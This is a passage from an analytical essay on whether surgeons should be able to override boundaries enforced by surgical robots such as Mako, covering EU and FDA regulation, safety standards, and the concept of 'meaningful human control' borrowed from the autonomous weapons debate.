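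A manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a model before the August 2028 deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives manufacturers a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid significant changes, even those that would give surgeons a better override.

High-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already on the market, have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. This deadline could apply to robots in public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities.

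From August 2028, manufacturers of medical devices with high-risk AI will have to comply with both the AI Act and the MDR, though they can combine the paperwork. The amendment moved machinery to a separate arrangement, in which AI requirements will be set in machinery law, but made no such change for medical devices, as the trade association MedTech Europe (2026) pointed out.

The European Commission may still narrow the overlap. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt secondary legislation specifying where manufacturers can rely on other product laws instead of particular requirements of the AI Act. It may limit Article 14, among other requirements, but only where the other law protects people at least as well.

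It would be hard to show this for the override. The MDR requires devices to be safe and to perform as intended, and MDCG relies on this general requirement to explain what the MDR contributes to human oversight. The MDR has no list of user powers like the one in Article 14. But it requires robots that are also machines to meet machinery law where that law is more specific, and machinery law generally requires an emergency stop.

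A Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework for AI in medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). If the EU adopts it, the surgeon's right to an override might depend more on the MDR than on Article 14.

### How the FDA reviews Mako

The FDA treats Mako as a class II (moderate-risk) device and reviews it through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed device, called the predicate. For the February 2026 clearance, which Innolitics reproduces, the predicate was Mako itself, as previously cleared.

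The regulation that applies to Mako is for stereotaxic instruments, which it describes as a rigid frame with a guide for positioning probes in the brain, spinal cord or another part of the nervous system. It was evidently not written for knee robots, and the description doesn't mention a boundary that a surgeon might need to cross.

The clearance summary mentions neither an override nor a stop. The FDA may have seen more than the public summary contains, so its reviewers may have considered the subject. But a surgeon can't learn from the summary what happens when they disagree with the robot.

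The 510(k) route tends to preserve existing designs. If Stryker wanted to let surgeons cut past Mako's boundary with the saw running, it would have to show that the robot was still as safe and effective as its predicate, which it doesn't have to do if it leaves the boundary as it is. But small changes can add up over many clearances until a robot is very different from the original predicate. Lee and colleagues call this predicate creep.

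Of the 49 robots in their count, 44 went through the 510(k) route and five through De Novo review, which is for devices without a predicate. Only 19 robots (39%) had accompanying clinical test data, including 13 of the 42 at level 1. For most of these robots, then, the FDA records contain no clinical evidence of how surgeons use or override them.

Lee and colleagues also report that the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, to emphasise that the surgeon must directly and continuously control the instruments. This requirement covers who moves and activates the tool, but doesn't specify whose command takes priority when the surgeon and robot conflict. With Mako, for example, the surgeon moves the saw but can't cut past the robot's boundary.

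The FDA's description also fits some cleared robots poorly. The TSolution One, which the agency first cleared in 2015, mills bone automatically while the surgeon watches. For robots at levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews the plan or action and decides whether the robot should carry it out. Lee and colleagues doubt that this review will be enough for more autonomous robots. Some expect the FDA to put those robots in class III, its highest-risk category.

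### What the technical standards cover

Standards are generally voluntary, but manufacturers often follow them to show that they meet legal requirements. Patients and surgeons can read a public description of each ISO or IEC standard, but they usually have to buy the document to see the detailed requirements.

IEC 80601-2-77 covers the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. It is the most relevant of the three, but the public description of its scope doesn't make clear whether a surgeon must be able to override a correction.

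IEC TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. It helps manufacturers classify a device's degree of autonomy and account for it when they manage risks and design for usability. Lee and colleagues criticise it for concentrating on technical measures and leaving out the interactions between people and robots that matter for safety. If they are right, the report offers little help with designing an override.

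ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer of any medical device to identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduce the risks, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer must also check whether each safety measure creates new hazards. This check applies both to a boundary and to the means of overriding it.

### An override as a risk to justify

A boundary around an artery is a safety measure, and the MDR and ISO 14971 rank safety measures in a similar order. The manufacturer should first make the design safe, then add protective measures for the remaining risks, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. Replacing the boundary with an instruction in the manual to avoid the artery would therefore be hard to defend.

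But the boundary can also block a movement the patient needs, so the manufacturer has to weigh that hazard against the risk of a mistaken override. With invented numbers, the comparison for 10,000 operations might look like this:

| Design | Serious injuries because the boundary blocked a necessary movement | Serious injuries because the surgeon wrongly released the boundary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
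| No override | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Override pedal | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Override pedal with a confirmation step | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In this example, a simple pedal makes the robot more dangerous, while a pedal with a confirmation step makes it safer, even though the extra step sometimes delays the surgeon too long. A manufacturer with these figures could justify an override but would have to choose its trigger carefully. The experiments described earlier don't provide real figures for this comparison.

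Mako's Free Mode largely avoids the risk of a mistaken release, because the saw is already off.

According to the MDCG's FAQ, how far a healthcare professional can override a surgical robot they oversee may vary with the risk. But the FAQ also states that the software of a highly autonomous robot "should not allow human intervention in critical parts of the surgical operation", because this could put the patient at risk. The manufacturer has to address this in its risk assessment. The FAQ isn't legally binding and doesn't represent the Commission's official position.

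The wording could mean that the surgeon should never be able to intervene during a critical part, or only that the robot should prevent interventions that would endanger the patient. The second reading fits the example of a robot stopped in mid-stitch and is easier to reconcile with Article 14, which requires powers of intervention only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate.

The broader reading would remove the override where a robot's mistake can do the most harm. Clipping a vessel is a critical part of the operation, and if the robot is about to clip the wrong one, the surgeon may be the only one who can see the mistake. A manufacturer that locked the surgeon out at that point would need strong evidence that its robot makes fewer dangerous errors than surgeons would make by intervening.

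## Whether an override option amounts to meaningful human control

Even an override that satisfies Article 14 may not give the surgeon "meaningful human control". The answer depends on the meaning of that term, which comes from a debate about weapons.

### The origin in the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate over autonomous weapons in April 2013 through Article 36's *Killer Robots*. Article 36 is a British organisation that works to prevent unnecessary harm from weapons. The UK government had promised that weapons would always be under human control, but the Ministry of Defence had argued in a 2011 note that an unmanned aircraft could legally fire on the basis of its own sensors if its software properly applied the laws of war. Article 36 wanted the government to explain what it meant by control. Somebody sets the mission's parameters even for a fully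 autonomous weapon, and the organisation didn't think that was enough control.

It called for control over each attack, with at least three elements. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for choosing a target and the likely effects. One of them must start the attack by a positive action, and they must be accountable for the outcome.

*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), Article 36's briefing paper for diplomats, gives the best-known example of human control that is not meaningful: a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. A surgeon who pressed an override pedal whenever a warning lamp lit up would be in much the same position.

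The briefing paper also discusses weapons that armies already had. With a sensor-fused weapon, a commander chooses an area, and the weapon attacks the first object in it that matches a set profile, such as the heat of a tank's engine, which a tractor or a school bus might also match. If the area is small and the time is short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there.

Virtual fixtures raise a similar problem, because the robot protects the coordinates where a scan located an artery, not the artery itself. The surgeon's control over the result therefore depends partly on how far the tissue could have moved since the scan.

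Article 36's requirement that a person take a positive action is harder to apply to surgical robots. Under that rule, a weapon does nothing until a person acts, whereas a robotic correction takes effect by itself and the surgeon acts only to reverse it. Surgery therefore needs an account of control that doesn't require a person to start every action.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account of control on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. They hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. A severe fear of going outside can prevent that response, because someone may see a good reason to help an injured person in the street and still be unable to act on it. The paper treats a machine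 as part of the decision process of the people who design and use it, and sets two conditions for human control.

The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of those people and to the relevant facts. What matters is how the system would behave if the reasons or facts were different, an idea they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For a boundary around an artery, the test could be:

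- If crossing would injure the artery and nothing justified the injury, the robot would stop the tool.
- If the patient needed the surgeon to cross, the robot would let the tool through.

The robot doesn't have to get this right every time, but somebody has to decide how reliable is reliable enough.

Good results don't prove that a system tracks the right thing. For example, image-recognition software learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

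The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The relevant decision can come well before the harm. For example, a drunk driver who causes a crash is responsible because they chose to drink.

Neither condition mentions the operator specifically. A self-driving car, for instance, should respond to society's traffic rules, and possibly not to one driver's odd interpretation of them. The person in control also does not have to be nearby or act at the last moment.

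### A slip at a well-placed boundary

Suppose a surgeon has outlined an artery and checked the registration. During the operation the surgeon's hand jerks towards the artery, and a firm boundary stops the tool.

A robot that stops at a boundary instead of following the surgeon's hand into an artery has disobeyed a command. But if the surgeon had no reason for the movement, the reason for drawing the boundary still applies, and the correction tracks the surgeon's considered reasons better than obedience would have. A robot that obeys every command therefore isn't necessarily under better control.

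Tracing is also straightforward here if the surgeon understands how the boundary works and accepts responsibility for using it.

A surgeon who deliberately pushes against the robot's correction can also be wrong. If the surgeon mistakes an artery for another vessel and decides to cut it, that intention conflicts with the more important aim of not harming the patient, and a robot that yields will carry out the mistake. An override therefore improves tracking, meaning the robot's responsiveness to the relevant human reasons, only where the surgeon's assessment of the facts is more accurate than the robot's.

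### A misplaced boundary

Suppose the registration is wrong by 3 mm and the boundary covers a small bleeding vessel that the surgeon needs to reach. The surgeon can see that the artery is elsewhere and pushes towards the bleeding, but the robot blocks the tool.

The robot is doing exactly what it did when the hand slipped, but this time it is protecting the wrong tissue, much as the image software was responding to snow. The surgeon drew the boundary to protect the artery, and the engineers presumably built the robot for the same purpose, so blocking the tool here does not serve the reasons either had.

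An override lets the surgeon supply the fact the robot lacks, so the surgeon and robot together can pass a test that the robot fails alone. But this works only if the surgeon notices the error, and the experiments described earlier suggest that people often miss such errors.

Control also depends on what the surgeon already knows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a fuel gauge that always shows 10% too much. A crew that knows this can correct for it, but a new crew that hasn't been told can't. Similarly, a surgeon who knows that a boundary lies 1 mm too deep may have adequate control over it, while a colleague who takes over halfway through the operation without being told may not.

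The table shows whether each design does what the patient needs. In the first and last cases, the boundary is in the right place.

| Design | The hand slips towards the artery | The surgeon rightly crosses a misplaced boundary | The surgeon mistakes the artery for another vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boundary | No | Yes | No |
| Firm boundary without an override | Yes | No | Yes |
| Firm boundary with an override pedal | Yes | Yes, if the surgeon notices the error and has time | No, if the surgeon presses the pedal |

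None of these designs handles all three cases. Which one tracks best overall depends on how often each case occurs and how serious the injuries are.

### Tracing on paper and in practice

A hospital's records may show that the surgeon took a training course, approved the plan and had a working override pedal. If the robot then injures a nerve and the surgeon never pressed the pedal, the tracing condition may not be met, even though an investigator can easily trace the injury to the surgeon.

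Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain how a weapon can be used even though no one both understands it and feels responsible for its use. The programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

The same could happen in an operating room. Suppose the robot's engineers know the registration can be off by 3 mm in some patients, but think it is up to the surgeon to decide when to rely on it. The surgeon agrees, but believes the error never exceeds 1 mm. Even with an override pedal, nobody meets both parts of the condition.

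A surgeon who understands the robot perfectly may have only 0.6 seconds to act. The definition of tracing includes understanding but not time, so this surgeon could satisfy it on a literal reading. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes. If the surgeon can't act in time, control has to lie with someone who could have prevented the injury earlier, such as the engineer who set the tool's speed or whoever checked the fixture before the tool moved. If the surgeon did that check, their control comes from the check rather than the pedal.

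### Neither necessary nor sufficient

On this account, an override is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control.

An override option is neither sufficient nor necessary for meaningful human control. A surgeon can have an override without the knowledge or time to use it, and a robot may meet both conditions for meaningful human control without one. A plausible example is the hard constraints that Marinho and colleagues designed to stop instrument shafts from colliding outside the surgeon's view. If the robot's model is accurate, and the robot's makers understand the constraints and take responsibility for them, an override would add little because the surgeon can't see the shafts.

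If a boundary may be misplaced and the surgeon can see the tissue, the surgeon needs some way to act on their judgement. An override is the most direct way. If the operation can wait, moving the boundary may work just as well, as when a surgeon using Mako changes the plan.

Ficuciello and colleagues argue in their 2019 paper that the surgeon must be able to override corrections. This is a stricter requirement than tracking and tracing, which allow control to lie with a designer or in a decision the surgeon made earlier. Their paper cites the 2018 account but doesn't derive the override requirement from it.

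Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions but don't claim that together they are sufficient. One informed engineer far from the hospital could satisfy the wording of the tracing condition, but a patient might reasonably also want someone in the room who can act. This is the best argument for the stricter requirement.

### The surgeon as a moral crumple zone

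One objection to relying on an override is that it can turn the surgeon into a moral crumple zone. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Elish (2019) developed the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* by examining several high-profile accidents with automated systems and how the media covered them.

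Elish had presented the idea before. An abstract in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* describes the common assurance that the judgement of a "human in the loop" can always overrule the automation. According to the abstract, shared control is more complicated in practice, especially regarding accountability.

An override pedal could serve as this kind of assurance, and the manufacturer could point to it after an injury.

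A surgeon needs evidence to rebut the accusation in the way Ficuciello and colleagues suggest. The robot could record when each correction began, what the display showed and when the injury became unavoidable. A log showing that the tool reached the nerve 0.6 seconds after leaving its path would make it hard to argue that the surgeon should have stopped the tool. Independent investigators would need access to the log, since the manufacturer would otherwise control the main evidence about its own product.

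The objection is a good reason not to treat the presence of an override as proof that the surgeon was in control. But removing the override would be a poor response, because it would protect the surgeon from blame by taking away a possible protection for the patient.

### Rules that legitimise poor supervision

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms that governments use. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies legitimise flawed algorithms and create a false sense of security.

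If he is right about surgery too, requiring an override option could do harm. A regulator might accept a less reliable boundary because the surgeon can overrule it, even though surgeons rarely notice when it is wrong.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, cite evidence that automation bias gets worse when people can only override decisions a machine has already made.

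Green's evidence doesn't transfer directly to surgical robots. An official who receives an algorithm's prediction about a person may not learn for months whether it was right, whereas a surgeon can often see the tissue and feel the tool stop. But the official usually has more time to decide.

He proposes that a government agency should have to show that human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. A manufacturer could do something similar by testing surgeons on simulators with deliberately misplaced boundaries, without telling them which ones are wrong. If only 90% of surgeons would catch a given error, the chance that 29 randomly chosen surgeons would all catch it is

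0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.047

or just under 5%. So if all 29 did catch it, the manufacturer would have fairly strong evidence that more than 90% of surgeons would do so under the same conditions. To support a figure of 99%, it would need 299 surgeons with no failures.

If many surgeons failed the test, the manufacturer would have to make the robot safe without counting on the override. It could still keep the override for the surgeons who do notice, as long as mistaken overrides didn't cause more harm than correct ones prevented.

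### Whether the concept is too vague

Another objection is that "meaningful human control" is too vague to guide design. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces some of this vagueness to later uses of the phrase. The advocacy group Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, but others began to use the phrase without saying what people were supposed to control, so it could mean control over a whole weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

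The same ambiguity affects surgical robots. A manufacturer and a surgeon could agree that the surgeon must be in control and still disagree about whether a stop button is enough.

Article 36's *Remarks prepared for the CCW debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2015), written for a meeting under the UN convention on conventional weapons, replied to states that called meaningful human control a vague concept. Article 36 said that some of these states had also given assurances that weapons would always be under human control, and that they should be able to explain how. A surgeon could ask for the same explanation from a manufacturer whose brochure says that "the surgeon is always in control".

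This reply assigns the burden of explanation correctly, but an engineer can't use it, or the tracking and tracing conditions, to determine how much control is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about whose reasons a system should follow, and that the required reliability depends on the system's purpose.

The concept of meaningful human control is more useful when it raises questions that engineers can turn into requirements for a particular robot. For example, they could specify the largest registration error the robot may leave undetected, the minimum time between a warning and an injury, and the share of surgeons who must catch a misplaced boundary in tests. People would still disagree, but their disagreements would be about specific numbers.

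### Control that varies with context

Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single form of control suits every weapon. They examine three policies that would each apply to all weapons, and find problems with every one. The last column of the table extends the comparison to robotic corrections.

| Policy | Problem with weapons | Surgical counterpart and its problem |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed autonomy: the weapon chooses targets within an area and time set beforehand | Civilians may enter the area after the weapon is active | A firm boundary set before the operation; the tissue may move |
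| Denied autonomy: people make every targeting decision | It rules out missile defences that have long been considered acceptable | No corrections at all; a slip may reach the artery |
| Supervised autonomy: a person watches and can abort an attack | The weapon may act too fast, and the person may trust it too much | Corrections stand unless the surgeon overrides them; the surgeon may lack time or trust the robot too much |

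Under one proposal for weapons, a person chooses each target by default, though a program may suggest options. States can agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, but only if human control still catches malfunctions before they cause unlawful harm, ensures that someone is accountable, and leaves decisions about people's lives to moral agents.

Defences against incoming missiles are one such exception. A person might be too slow if they had to approve each interception, so the power to veto may be enough. For a sentry robot in a well-controlled area, they suggest that a person should approve each attack. Where states can't agree on an exception, the default applies.

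Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2021 chapter applies the same general approach to surgery as the 2019 argument, but it doesn't propose a default rule for surgical robots. Such a rule could require an override option unless the manufacturer shows that a particular correction is safer without one, as may be true of the constraints on hidden instrument shafts.

A default settles who has to produce the evidence. Without one, "it depends on the context" can excuse almost any design. The choice of default is less obvious in surgery than in war. If people disagree about an autonomous weapon, they can leave targeting decisions to humans in the meantime. A robot that enforces a surgical boundary can injure the patient either by blocking the surgeon or by yielding, so a default in favour of the override also needs evidence.

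A boundary that needs no override while the surgeon is working on bone may need one a minute later when a vessel starts to bleed. If the robot changed its override rules whenever the situation changed, the surgeon could make a mode error, such as expecting an override that wasn't available. Keeping the same rule throughout the operation could be safer, even if that rule is slightly less suitable.

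### Dividing responsibility among surgeon, maker and hospital

Aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, provide a model for dividing responsibility between human and machine. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the system but may override it in some cases, such as when the other aircraft's pilot is obviously overriding theirs.

The pilot has to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and then can't avoid a collision may be responsible because of that omission. But the pilot also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and the designers have a duty to build the system so that the check isn't impossible or unduly difficult.

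For a surgical robot, the manufacturer would have to disclose how large the registration error can be and provide a practical way to check it. The surgeon would have to do the check and know when an override is justified. The hospital would have to train its staff, allow time for the check and keep other instruments ready in case the robot fails.

Training has to do more than certify surgeons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to study whether people are able and motivated in practice to do what the system requires of them. If a hospital schedules operations so tightly that surgeons routinely skip the registration check, it can't reasonably blame only the surgeon who skips it.

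The table applies this division to an injury caused by a boundary that was 3 mm out of place.

| What happened before the injury | Who seems mainly responsible |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer knew that such errors occurred and didn't disclose them | The manufacturer |
| The manufacturer disclosed the problem, but the hospital didn't pass on the warning or train the surgeon | The hospital |
| A trained surgeon had time to check the boundary and chose not to | The surgeon |
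| The surgeon noticed the error, but the override didn't work because the hospital had neglected maintenance | The hospital |
| Everyone did what they should, and no available check would have revealed the error | Possibly nobody |

Real cases will often combine several of these failures. A surgeon's carelessness doesn't excuse a manufacturer that hid a defect, so each can be fully to blame for their own part.

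In the last row, blame would probably fall on the surgeon, who was holding the tool. The patient may still deserve compensation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and the opportunity to act differently. The law could therefore make the manufacturer or hospital pay for the injury without anyone having to claim that the surgeon should have used the override.
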